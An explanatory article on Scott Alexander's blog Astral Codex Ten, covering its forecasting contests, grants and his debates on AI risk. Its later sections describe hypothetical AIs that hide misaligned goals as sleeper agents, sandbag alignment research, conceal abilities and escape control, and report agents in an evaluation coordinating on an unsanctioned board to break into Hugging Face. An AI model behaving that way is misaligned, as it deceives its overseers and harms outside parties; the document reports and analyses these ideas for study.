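# Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten and its writing on AI risk

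## The blog, its prediction contests and its grants

Astral Codex Ten (ACX) is a blog on science, medicine, philosophy, politics and the future of technology. Its author, the San Francisco Bay Area psychiatrist Scott Alexander, often writes about whether advanced AI could destroy or disempower humanity. The blog succeeds Slate Star Codex, which Alexander started in February 2013 and took offline in June 2020 because a New York Times reporter planned to print his surname (his pen name is his first and middle names). He restored the old posts within weeks. On 21 January 2021 he opened the new blog on the newsletter platform Substack, where he gave his full name, Scott Alexander Siskind.

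The core readership comes from two overlapping movements. Rationalists, who first gathered around the website LessWrong, try to reason better by thinking in probabilities and watching for their own biases. Effective altruists try to work out where a donation or a career does the most good. In a 2017 survey of effective altruists, Slate Star Codex was the fourth most common way respondents had first heard of the movement. Readers now hold meetups in about two hundred cities, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has praised the blog. About 3,300 people entered the 2023 prediction contest, so the active audience is at least that large.

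Readers need a few terms to follow the AI posts. In 2026, Alexander used artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Superintelligence is AI clearly better than the best humans in nearly every field. Alignment is the work of getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend, and an AI with other goals is misaligned. Recursive self-improvement happens when AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. If this happens fast, the time between AGI and superintelligence could be short, leaving little time to notice and fix a misaligned system.

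Alexander is not an AI researcher, and much of his AI writing explains technical disputes between specialists. He sets out each side for lay readers and gives his own view. He also reviews books, answers critics at length, and makes numerical forecasts, including a bet on image generators and the scenario AI 2027, which he wrote with the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others. His interest in AI risk predates ACX. In "Meditations on Moloch", a long Slate Star Codex essay, he treated AI risk as one case of a broader problem, in which competitors would all gain if everyone held back, but any competitor that holds back alone loses.

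### The prediction contest

For years Alexander published his own predictions for the coming year, each with a probability. From 2022 readers could compete by putting a percentage on each yes-or-no question on a list they get in January. Two graduate students, Sam Marks and Eric Neyman, graded the first contest by log-loss, which penalizes overconfidence heavily. The penalty on each question is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what then happened. A forecaster who says 90% gets a penalty of about 0.11 if right and 2.30 if wrong, while one who says 50% gets 0.69 either way.

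In the 2022 contest, 508 people answered 71 questions, such as whether Russia would invade Ukraine. Alexander reported in *Who Predicted 2022* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that answering 50% to every question would have beaten 11% of contestants. The average of all 508 forecasts beat 84% of them. Averaging works because individual errors in opposite directions cancel, while shared knowledge remains. The typical "superforecaster" (a term the psychologist Philip Tetlock's group uses for people who consistently forecast unusually well) did as well alone, and the average of the twelve participating superforecasters' forecasts reached the 97th percentile. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a probability, reached the 99.5th, but traders could take as long as they liked, while contestants had at most five minutes per question.

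Alexander split the 2023 contest in two. About 3,300 people answered fifty questions under the five-minute rule, and 460 then received the whole list of guesses and could research as much as they wanted. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) reported that the crowd average came out at the 95th percentile and the superforecasters' average did better still, though the median superforecaster slipped to the 70th. Marks and Neyman had thought that bigger markets might outperform every other method, but Manifold, a play-money site, placed at the 89th percentile, worse than the median guess of 150 contestants picked at random. Metaculus, which asks forecasters for probabilities instead of bets and gives more weight to those with good records, placed at the 99.5th. Alexander concluded that Metaculus beats the alternatives. One year of fifty questions is weak evidence for that, especially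 since several of them (Bitcoin, inflation, share prices) tend to move together, and the markets' fall from one year to the next shows how unstable such a ranking can be. The more modest finding that an average beats nearly everyone in it held in both years.

Winning seems to depend partly on luck. Five of the fifteen top scorers of 2022 entered again and averaged the 88th percentile, a good result but well short of the prizes. Ryan Kupyn, the 2022 winner, said he thought others were underrating the chance that Ukraine would be invaded, and he tilted his answers on inflation and asset prices to match, since finishing last was no worse for him than finishing second. This strategy can help someone win a contest, but it makes their forecasts less informative. A few people do seem to score well consistently. Peter Wildeford, an effective-altruist researcher, came 20th in 2022, landed around the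 98th percentile in 2023, and finished first of 2,975 in the 2025 contest, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* (2026). Alexander himself scored in the 54th percentile the first year and the 88th the second.

Metaculus has run the contest since 2024. Its *ACX 2025 Predictions Contest* (2025) raised the prize pool from $2,500 to $10,000, and Metaculus ranks people by a snapshot of their forecasts taken in January. Readers supplied all the questions for 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) invited them to enter bots as well. Bots had done well in the 2025 contest, where the best two came 9th and 11th.

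### Machines that forecast

Within months the bots had caught up with the best human forecasters. In his Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander explained that an AI forecaster is usually an ordinary frontier model inside a "scaffold", a program that guides it through a long research process with prompts and tools. People and machines answer the same fifty or so questions in the seasonal Metaculus Cup. In the tournament he discussed, humans took the top two places and an AI from the startup Preseen came third, a result he called a statistical dead heat.

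Warren Hatch runs Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by human superforecasters. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, he objected that ForecastBench, the leaderboard that compares AI with superforecasters, uses human predictions that are two years old and made on different questions. That is a fair complaint about ForecastBench, but it doesn't apply to the Metaculus Cup. Older evidence also favoured humans. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) lists four quarterly comparisons, from mid-2024 to mid-2025, in which professionals outscored bots every time, three times by a statistically significant margin, but those bots are more than a year out of date. On 19 November 2026, Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, with general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind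 the specialised systems.

The word "traditional" is an important limit. After talking to staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, Alexander discussed three kinds of question on which nobody has yet shown the same success.

Conditional questions have the form "if the Democrats win the next election, how likely is a stock market crash?" Policymakers care about these far more than about plain predictions. In the institute's tests about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions, and the experts Alexander spoke to still put it below top superforecasters.

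Causal questions are harder still. Suppose a bad economy makes the Democrats win and then continues into the following year. A correct conditional forecast will link a Democratic victory with a bad economy, even though the victory didn't cause it. One remedy is to make a forecast for every combination of the other factors that matter, such as the state of the economy beforehand and whether there is a war, and then change only the election result. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations, which would be an unreasonable number to ask people to forecast but would take an AI only some extra computing. The answers are hard to check because history runs only once. The institute gets around this by having AIs forecast games of *Freeciv*, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which researchers can reload a saved game, alter one thing and see what changes.

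The last kind is AI progress, which top human and AI forecasters have underestimated year after year. In the summer of 2026, Alexander noted, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. Some experts deny that there is any special anomaly. Still, the crowd's skill at forecasting elections and inflation in the contests has not carried over to AI progress, the subject on which ACX readers most want forecasts.

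### ACX Grants

ACX Grants funds readers' charitable and scientific projects. Astral Codex Ten's *Apply For An ACX Grant 2025* (2025) describes the process. Applicants fill out a form, which takes 15 to 30 minutes. Volunteer evaluators who know the field review the promising applications and may call or email with questions. Alexander said he made all the final decisions in the first round. He announces the winners on the blog, and Manifund, a charity that grew out of Manifold, then wires the money. Most grants are between $5,000 and $50,000.

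For the 2025 grants, Alexander planned to put in $200,000 and hoped other donors would add $800,000. His own share came originally from cryptocurrency that readers gave him or used to buy digital tokens of his posts. He later moved some of it into AI stocks. He regards this money as unearned and thought it would last about five more rounds. That year he also began asking some grantees for a claim on future equity if their projects became valuable companies, so that the proceeds could pay for later grants.

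In 2024, rejected applicants could also seek funding through an "impact market" at Manifund. An investor pays for a project upfront and receives an impact certificate, which is a share in the credit for any good the project does. If the project works, a charitable funder buys the certificate at a price that reflects the result, so the investor, not the funder, bears the risk of failure. For legal reasons, any profit had to go to charity. Alexander had five possible buyers lined up, including the next year's ACX Grants, but as of Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (October 2025), he had not yet dealt with the certificates.

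Alexander has published the results of three grant rounds, in December 2021 (*ACX Grants Results*), February 2024 (*ACX Grants Results 2024*) and October 2025. He expected the next round to begin in late 2026 or early 2027. The sums below add up the awards he listed, and the AI column includes policy work and journalism.

| Results | Awards | Total | AI safety | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
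| December 2021 | 38 | about $1.65 million | no separate category | $40,000 (2%) |
| February 2024 | 33 | about $1.31 million | $196,000 (15%) | $7,000 (under 1%) |
| October 2025 | 42, of which 39 public | about $1.65 million (public awards) | $165,000 (10%) | $80,000 (5%) |

These shares are small despite Alexander's preoccupation with AI risk, and they are a poor measure of his priorities. In 2021 he passed every AI application to the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective-altruist grantmaker with more money and expertise. In 2024 he mostly wanted to avoid alignment projects but made two exceptions because his evaluators liked the applicants, and he promised to stick to his rule from then on.

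The largest AI effort grew out of a $90,000 grant that Alexander made in 2021 to an Australian political operative from his comment section, admitting that he had no idea yet what to do with him. The work became Good Ancestors, a lobbying group that received $65,000 in each of 2024 and 2025 and gave evidence on AI safety to the Australian Senate. In *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, from June 2025, Alexander credited the group with getting the government to sign an international declaration on AI safety. He also guessed that it had moved Australia's handling of the risk from a 50th-percentile outcome to a 60th, though that would be hard to check.

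Michael Sklar received $100,000 in 2021 to speed up the American drug regulator's review of clinical trial designs. After GPT-4 appeared, his team dropped the project for AI safety, renamed itself Confirm Labs and worked on adversarial attacks and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Alexander approved but wondered how the original plan would have turned out. Apart Research, which trains new alignment researchers, was one of the two exceptions of 2024 and received $59,000. It sent no update, and Alexander noted that it seemed to need money urgently. A $5,000 grant in the 2025 round paid for computing power to generate about five thousand novels in which AI turns out well, on the theory that models trained on such stories might imitate them. Alexander had suggested the project as a joke in a post that was sceptical of this theory.

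The blog's grants program gave $20,000 in 2021 to the founders of Manifold, a prediction market site. The site has since hosted more than 150,000 markets, and investors once valued it at $22 million, though it has struggled to earn revenue.

The first two rounds of grants cost about $3 million. To estimate roughly whether the money was well spent, Alexander starts with the funded startups, worth about $50 million, and assumes an early funder would get a 5% stake, or $2.5 million. He then supposes that the charitable projects, about four fifths of the total, did as well as the startups, which makes them "worth" $10 million. He offers this only as a sanity check, which is about right, since the valuations are old, one company accounts for much of the value, and the charities' equal success is purely an assumption.

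The follow-ups are a better record of what grantees did than of how well they succeeded, and they include failures. Two grantees returned their money, and Alexander could find no trace of a couple of others. Most of the evidence of success is the grantees' own account, and Alexander suspects that lobbyists are better than scientists at sounding successful. He can also be generous in what he counts as a success. One grant supported a campaign for approval voting in Seattle. The city council made a rival proposal for instant-runoff voting, apparently to spoil the campaign, and the rival proposal won. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander first asked whether this counted as a success, then listed it among the programme's accomplishments.

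The reviews also do not follow the 600 or so applicants whom Alexander turned down in the first round. Some of them presumably found money elsewhere and did well, so without comparing them with the grantees, one cannot tell how much difference the grants made. Even a perfect comparison would not fully measure the effect of AI safety grants, as Alexander concedes, because getting a government to regulate AI is an intermediate result and counts as a final one only if the regulation prevents a catastrophe.

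## Alexander's case for worry, and where it parts from Yudkowsky's

In June 2026, after a dispute with someone who had misread his beliefs about AI, Alexander wrote them all down in one post. *My AI Opinions* (2026) is mostly a list of definitions, each followed by a probability and the arguments for raising or lowering it.

He starts with AGI, which he thinks has a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He argues that in one sense AI is already clever enough for most office work, since it can answer questions in quantum physics. It falls short because it gets confused, makes things up, shows little initiative and has a poor grasp of its own situation. His main evidence that these faults are shrinking is a graph of time horizons from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured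 by how long the task takes a skilled human. Time horizons have grown exponentially, and if the trend continues, they will pass human level near the early end of his range.

Recursive self-improvement could make AGI arrive sooner. Alexander calls this one of the biggest blank spots in his model, because nobody knows how research behaves when there is far more AI talent than computing power to support it. Progress might stall or accelerate sharply. A worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 could delay AGI, and so could a scarcity of training data from the most capable humans. Part of the probability he gives to dates after 2045 is there in case he is wrong about everything.

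He then estimates how long three further changes will take, counting from the arrival of AGI.

| Change | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does half of knowledge-work jobs | under 3 years | under 10 years | no figure |
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | under 1 year | under 4 years | under 10 years |
| AI passes the point of no return | under 3 years | under 10 years | under 50 years |

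Alexander calls the wait until AI does half of knowledge-work jobs the "diffusion gap". Personal computers took about twenty years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. AI has spread faster so far, and an AGI could install itself and train the staff, but regulation could slow its adoption. The "superhuman gap", the wait until AI outperforms geniuses, has a shorter median. So in most of the futures he imagines, superhuman AI exists before offices have finished adopting human-level AI.

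The point of no return is the moment after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. The AI might be able to kill everyone at once, or it might control so much of the economy and government that people could no longer coordinate against it. Alexander admits that his figures for this point are a hand-wavy combination of his other estimates. Adding his median wait after AGI to his median date for AGI gives the mid-2040s, though medians don't strictly add.

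Commenters on Astral Codex Ten disputed the 2027 figure. One took it to mean that white-collar employment should be collapsing by the end of that year, and offered to bet against it at 3:1, but this leaves out the diffusion gap. Another multiplied Alexander's two 25% figures and got a one-in-sixteen chance that AI will have taken half of knowledge-work jobs by 2030. The chance his figures imply is likely somewhat higher, because the two are probably not independent. Very early AGI would probably come from fast self-improvement, which should also speed up adoption. A third objection is harder to answer. If AI does 90% of the work, the remaining tenth may become the bottleneck, and employers may hire more people to do it. AGI by Alexander's definition could then arrive without much change in the employment figures, which makes them a poor test of his forecast.

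### The odds of catastrophe

If companies pursued safety only as far as normal corporate incentives encourage, Alexander thinks there would be a 50% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return would want to eliminate humanity. Given the effort companies actually make, he says 20%. If those AIs don't eliminate humanity, he sees a further 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential. The AI might be partly misaligned, or aligned to a regime with abhorrent values, or a nuclear war or engineered plague might come along the way. Together these figures give

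0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44.

The 44% is conditional on AI crossing the point of no return, and it assumes that every AI that wants to eliminate humanity succeeds. The definition of that point nearly guarantees success, although another AI might still intervene. The condition is a poorer fit for a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence, which could well happen before AI crossed that point.

More than half of the total comes from the 30%, yet Alexander's arguments about dictatorship seem at odds with so high a number. He thinks a company boss who wanted to seize power through AI would need the help of alignment staff and security people, and he compares this to a hospital director getting doctors to murder his political enemies. A government coup worries him more, but even then he expects things would mostly go fine, because a dictator who is completely secure in a world of plenty has no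 reason except sadism to be brutal. If he is right about that, most of the 30% presumably has to come from partial misalignment and from wars or plagues, though the figure may be too low if he is wrong.

Three years earlier, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), he had put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 33%. He also listed other people's numbers: 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, 10–20% for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, about 30% for the average person working on alignment, and apparently over 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. His nearest equivalent in 2026 is the 20%, which assumes AI gets past the point of no return, so his overall estimate of extinction by misaligned AI must be no higher. He has therefore become less worried about extinction while AI has become far more capable. The size of the drop is uncertain,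 since he said in 2023 that his number went back and forth more than he could justify.

### Which AI comes first

Both posts depend on the order in which two abilities arrive. In the 2023 version, the first is the ability to invent a weapon that kills everyone and use it. An AI that could do this, a "world-killer", would have to work in secret while humans tried to catch it and switch it off. The second is the ability to work out how to prevent this. An AI working on prevention would have all the computing power, data and human help it wanted. Alexander expects the easier job to come first. By 2026 he was describing the second ability as that of the dumbest AI that could solve alignment. This AI might be no smarter than the best human researchers, because companies could run millions of copies and get the equivalent of centuries of thinking. If it arrives before any AI that can bring about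 the point of no return, people can set it to work on alignment.

The obvious worry is that the helpers are themselves misaligned. In the 2023 essay, Alexander imagines an AI that its makers train to bake cake. It ends up wanting an odd arrangement of sugar and fat molecules, which cake satisfies 94% and a certain useless crystal 99.9%. It knows humans would retrain it if it started making crystals, so it bakes cake and waits. If asked to solve alignment, such a sleeper agent would give them a solution that was convincing, easy to use and wrong.

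Alexander's 2026 post deals with a simpler trick, sandbagging, in which an AI pretends to work on a problem and fails on purpose. This may be easy to get away with in alignment research, which is partly philosophical and far from the tasks with clear answers and plentiful data that companies are best at training AI to do. But Alexander points out that a misaligned AI has an alignment problem of its own, because it wants its successor to share its goals. It would therefore have to do the research properly and give the humans a fake version, which is harder than just failing. He thinks people could plausibly catch this with lie detectors, probes of the model's internal workings, and scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising work that humans can't easily check unaided. They could also play AIs off against each other, by promising one that the future will include copies of it if it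 hands over the real research, and warning that rival AIs will probably get their way if it doesn't. This is a good argument if the AI expects to influence its successor, but an AI that expects humans to train the next model however they like has less reason to do the real work.

A lot then depends on how much easier it is to check a solution than to find one. Many high school students can use calculus, though it took Newton to invent it. But a friend of Alexander's pointed out that students can also use Newton's theory of gravity, and only Einstein noticed that it was subtly wrong. Alexander's answer is to start with the parts of alignment that people can test. If an AI produces a method for reading other AIs' goals, researchers can try it on many models and see whether it works.

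He also thinks the helpers may turn out well-meaning. Language models already seem to know human values, which people had traditionally feared nobody could fully teach a machine. Companies can use this knowledge through reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judges answers against written principles and its judgments guide further training. He is also encouraged by research on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way made it behave badly in many others. To Alexander, this suggests that models represent "good" and "evil" as broad directions, so training a model to behave well in a few areas may improve its behavior in the rest. The same result is also a reason to worry, since a small mistake in training could make a model's behavior worse in every area. He acknowledges that many current models already cheat to score well on their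 tasks.

Other disagreements affect how much time there would be between the first AI that could help with alignment and the first that could kill everyone. One is how soon AIs become coherent, that is, start to pursue a single goal relentlessly. Alexander wrote in 2023 that if this happens at something like an IQ of 150, he expects everyone to die, and if it happens at 1,000, he expects people to muddle through. Another is how hard it is to build a superweapon. A plague or nuclear war would also shut down the power stations an AI runs on, so the AI would first have to control most of industry or invent self-replicating nanomachines. Yudkowsky thinks a mind only slightly better than the best human might be able to invent them, while some scientists think they are impossible. The easier they are to invent, the less time there would be.

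### Why Yudkowsky expects the plan to fail

Nate Soares is president of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the original AI safety organisation. Yudkowsky and Soares's case is strongest on what anyone can learn from weaker AIs. Suppose an AI would turn on its makers if it could win. While it is too weak to win, its best strategy is to behave exactly as a loyal AI would. Researchers can only safely experiment on AIs in this weak state, so they can't learn from the results how an AI will behave once it is strong enough to win.

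It also doesn't help much that the AI understands what people want, since it can know its makers' values and still not share them. Evolution "trained" humans to have many children, and humans ended up wanting sex. Birth control let them have sex without having children, and learning what evolution had selected them for did not make them care about it. This is a direct reply to Alexander's hope that language models already know human values.

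Alexander discussed two of Yudkowsky's debates in 2022. *Practically-a-book review* (Alexander, 2022) covers the one with Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, about whether an AI could be powerful enough to save the world without being an agent, a system that makes plans to reach goals. Both men assumed that whoever built AGI first would have a short lead, between three months and two years in Yudkowsky's best case, and would have to use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AGI. Yudkowsky's example was nanomachines that melt the world's advanced computer chips. Ngo hoped that a "tool" AI could design something like this. A chess engine is a tool because it won't start learning to drive, however good it gets at chess. Ngo suggested a planner that takes any situation and goal, real or fictional, and writes out a plan without acting on it.

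Yudkowsky answered that the danger comes from the planning. If someone gives the planner the real world as its "hypothetical" situation, it will produce the same plans as the agent people feared. The humans would then have to carry out a plan they were not clever enough to check.

Alexander imagined a text predictor, GPT-∞, that completes any prompt perfectly. You could ask it for the text of a paper that solves alignment. But you could also ask it what a malevolent superintelligence would do in our situation, and it would describe every step correctly. It must therefore contain an accurate model of such an agent, and to behave like one it would only need a connection between that model and its own output. Training that rewards whatever works might create that connection by accident.

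The case for tool AIs convinced Alexander when he first read it, but Yudkowsky's argument made him doubt it. He still could not say whether the chance of a tool turning into an agent was 50% or 99%. When he asked, Yudkowsky told him that anything that looks 99% sure to work has perhaps a 50% chance in real life. That is a sensible warning to engineers, but it does not justify moving from "this could happen" to "this will almost certainly happen", and Yudkowsky's pessimism depends on the stronger claim. By 2026 Alexander assumed that the first AIs past the point of no return would have been trained to act as agents, which left the question of what they would want.

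### How fast the change comes

The debate with Christiano was about speed, which matters to Alexander's plan. If AI goes from harmless to unstoppable in a few days, there will be no intermediate AIs to do the alignment research. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, from April 2022, describes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. World output now doubles about every 25 years, and he expects it to complete a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one year, so that people will see the transformation coming. But he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

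Yudkowsky thought that a smooth curve could hide a sudden change. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper about it in a minor journal, and the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. An AI could make the jump look even sharper by hiding its abilities. If its IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and it needs 800 to build a superweapon, its best strategy is to hide them for a year. Yudkowsky also expected real jumps. He argued that human and chimpanzee brains differ mainly in size, yet only humans built nuclear weapons.

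Christiano replied that evolution had hardly been selecting chimpanzees for technology, so easy gains remained. AI companies, he argued, are always looking for useful abilities and will make such gains as they become possible. He made a similar argument about recursive self-improvement, saying that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky compared recursive self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, where a tiny change in the rate at which neutrons multiply determines whether the reaction dies out or runs away.

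Alexander found the reactor comparison confusing and mostly sided with Christiano. He noted that in some labs interns do much of the work but still need the professor for the hardest problems, which suggests that an AI could do two thirds of AI research before it could do all of it. Yudkowsky has to assume that better AI will barely speed up research for a long time and then suddenly speed it up a great deal, and Alexander saw no particular evidence for that.

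Alexander's verdict, "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally", described the audience's response to the debate. Forecasters on Metaculus gave Christiano's claim a 69% chance, about four points lower than before the debate, and a small survey of readers also moved towards Yudkowsky. Alexander himself advised preparing for both possibilities, and his 2026 estimates still allow for both. His median of four years from AGI to superhuman AI would leave some time for the helpers to work, but he also gives a 25% chance that it will take less than a year.

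### The book, and the wait for a warning shot

Yudkowsky and Soares put their case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Book Review* (2025), Alexander sides with the majority in AI safety, who put the risk of catastrophe at "5 or 15 or 30 percent" and look for the least bad gradual measures. They want to keep companies honest, help the more responsible ones stay in the race, study what goals AIs have, and decide on bigger steps when the danger is closer and easier to understand. Yudkowsky and Soares's organization, MIRI, seems to put the risk at 95–99%. Alexander writes that MIRI sees the gradual measures as like wearing a hard hat against an asteroid, and would rather immediately ban all research into more capable AI.

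Alexander and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether the world will get a clear and frightening signal while there is still time to act. Alexander recommends the book to general readers, but Asterisk's *More Was Possible* notes that he is much less certain than the book's authors about its main premise. Asterisk's reviewer thought this sort of endorsement was too easy, because even slightly different accounts of how AI might take over call for different research and different laws. Alexander's disagreement is a good example, since whether someone can wait or has to act now depends on whether they expect a signal.

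In 2026 Alexander gave a 50% chance of a "warning shot" before the point of no return. By this he means a specific AI-related disaster or near-disaster that scares people about AI safety as much as 9/11 scared them about terrorism, or as COVID scared them in March 2020. He expects AIs to become useful faster than they stop making stupid mistakes, so one might be able to plan something terrible but be too rash to wait until nobody could stop it. Even a rational AI might take the risk of acting early if it expected its makers to replace it soon. But there may be no warning shot, because people may be slow to give AI control of anything dangerous, or a superintelligence could emerge in a lab first and wait. Companies could also pass off smaller incidents as ordinary bugs.

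A test came the following month, in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company over it in November, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

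The break-in does not meet Alexander's definition, so his forecast remains open. One could call it a near-disaster, but it caused far less public fear than the definition requires. Within a month of 9/11 the United States was at war in Afghanistan, and in March 2020 governments closed schools and told people to stay at home. By contrast, the break-in led to an investigation and a lawsuit, and ordinary life went on.

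The incident still bears on his reasons for it. In June he had described AI failures as bizarre and uncoordinated, but the hundreds of agents that attacked a company together were coordinated. They were also rash enough to get caught, and he thinks that combination of coordination and rashness could produce a real warning shot. But if an attack like this frightens people so little, a warning shot may have to be far more destructive to have the effect he hopes for, and Yudkowsky and Soares have a point in not wanting to count on one.

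### Whether to pause

Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt under international supervision, with monitoring of anyone who has more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024. Alexander has been more cautious. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* covered a debate among people who all considered AI dangerous but disagreed about what a pause was, whether it was possible and whether it would help. They roughly agreed that in a successful pause, governments would ban models above some size, such as those trained with more computing power than GPT-4, and would leave smaller ones alone or put them under a regulator like the one for medicines.

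In April 2026 Astral Codex Ten ran *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue in which a Supporter proposes that America and China pause together, under rules that both can enforce. The Opponent keeps replying that America must not pause alone. The Supporter agrees, and admits that China might refuse or might sign and then cheat. He would gladly debate those problems instead of a unilateral pause, which he hasn't proposed. Many commenters called the Opponent a straw man, while others said they had met people who argue this way. The complaint is fair in one respect, because the Supporter raises the serious objections himself and then answers them, so nobody in the dialogue presses them.

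One commenter argued that a pause in training would not stop China from building chip factories, so if China began to cheat several years later, America's lead would be mostly gone. Another replied that this makes now the best time to negotiate, because China has more reason to sign while it is behind. Another worry was that both governments would sign and then continue in secret. Some thought even secret development would be slower, since companies could no longer sell each new model and improve it with the public's help. But safety researchers would be left studying old public models while the military built new ones that no outsider could examine. Alexander's plan depends on researchers studying each generation of AI before the next one arrives, so a pause that made the work secret could harm the plan more than no pause would. Preventing that would require inspections of military programmes,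 and one commenter put the odds of the US military voluntarily admitting Chinese inspectors at close to zero.

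## The sceptics' case, and the bets that tested it

The people arguing over a pause all thought that AI might wipe out humanity. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks most scenarios of this kind are preposterous, and he was already sceptical of them in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. On 20 September 2026 Alexander, frustrated by Pinker's posts on social media, challenged him to a public debate.

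Pinker declined six days later. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), published in the magazine Quillette, he called formal debates a spectator sport that reduces a complex question to two sides and rewards the best put-down. He added that if Alexander likes bets, they should be on predictions that someone can check. Alexander had also accused him of personal attacks, for making or promoting claims that people who fear AI are paranoid, or that their unconventional lives make them untrustworthy. Pinker apologised for any offence and praised Alexander's integrity, but he stood by the word "preposterous" because it described an idea, not a person. He accepts that AI has real dangers and thinks "doomerism" may be counterproductive.

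Alexander replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). Before turning to the arguments, he agreed that debates are a bad way to find the truth, but said he had wanted one because he considered Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable.

### Is intelligence one thing?

Pinker first argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. He says people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence instead as a quantity of power, which lets them draw a line from animals through dull and clever humans to AI, and on to a machine that knows everything. He also argues that a system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, however clever it is.

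Alexander thinks his case depends on a much weaker claim. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass humans. He expects progress to level off eventually, but knows of no good reason why it would do so just below the human level.

He also went through Pinker's record. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more* (2022), Pinker admitted that GPT-3 had refuted his intuitions about what such a network could do. He granted that bigger models might avoid GPT-3's blunders but guessed that they wouldn't, and said that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief. In 2023 he noted that AIs could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would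 improve exponentially. By the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Alexander then argued that intelligence does behave rather like a single quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. The AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

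The correlation is a good reason not to expect AI to become brilliant in one area and stay stupid in the rest. But *g* is a tendency across many skills, and a system can score high on it and still have a glaring weakness, so a milder form of Pinker's view is still plausible. His point about experiment also holds. An AI can make discoveries in mathematics by thought alone, but it probably couldn't design a plague or a nanomachine without trials, which would slow it down and give people more chance to notice. This protection is limited, because a machine could be far from omniscient and still outwit the people guarding it.

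### Motives, dependence and odds

Pinker also doubts that a cleverer machine would want power. In the 2022 debate he ridiculed the idea of a tool that develops an alpha male's lust for domination. Alexander's scenarios don't require such a desire. In his 2023 essay, an AI that would rather make crystals than cake hides this preference only because its makers would retrain it, and it would have the same reason to escape their control. Any goal that the makers would want to remove gives an AI some motive to stop them. It remains uncertain whether training will leave an AI with such a goal, and whether the AI will pursue it hard enough to fight its makers. Alexander thinks this is less likely than not.

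Pinker also argues that AI depends on people. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire that awards the two men points in Rand's voice, gives Pinker's reasoning that people make the chips and generate the electricity, which is insurance against an apocalypse. Alexander expects people to hand over control of both themselves. He has conceded part of Pinker's point, since he thinks an AI without nanomachines would have to control most of industry before it could safely kill everyone. This protection lasts as long as humans run the chip factories and the grid, and it weakens with every part of them that companies automate.

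According to Robbins, Pinker and Alexander also argued over whether AI can suffer. Pinker called concern about AI suffering "depraved". Alexander cited a "pain vector" inside a model and compared the doubters to surgeons who once operated on infants without anaesthetic.

Pinker scorns numerical odds of extinction as "moods with decimal points". In his essay of 23 November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), he gives Alexander's odds as between one in five and one in three, and notes that this makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. He leaves out the condition Alexander attached to the lower figure, that AI has first passed the point of no return. Four days later Pinker was a guest on Michael Shermer's podcast, in the episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026), which also covered where such precise-sounding estimates come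 from.

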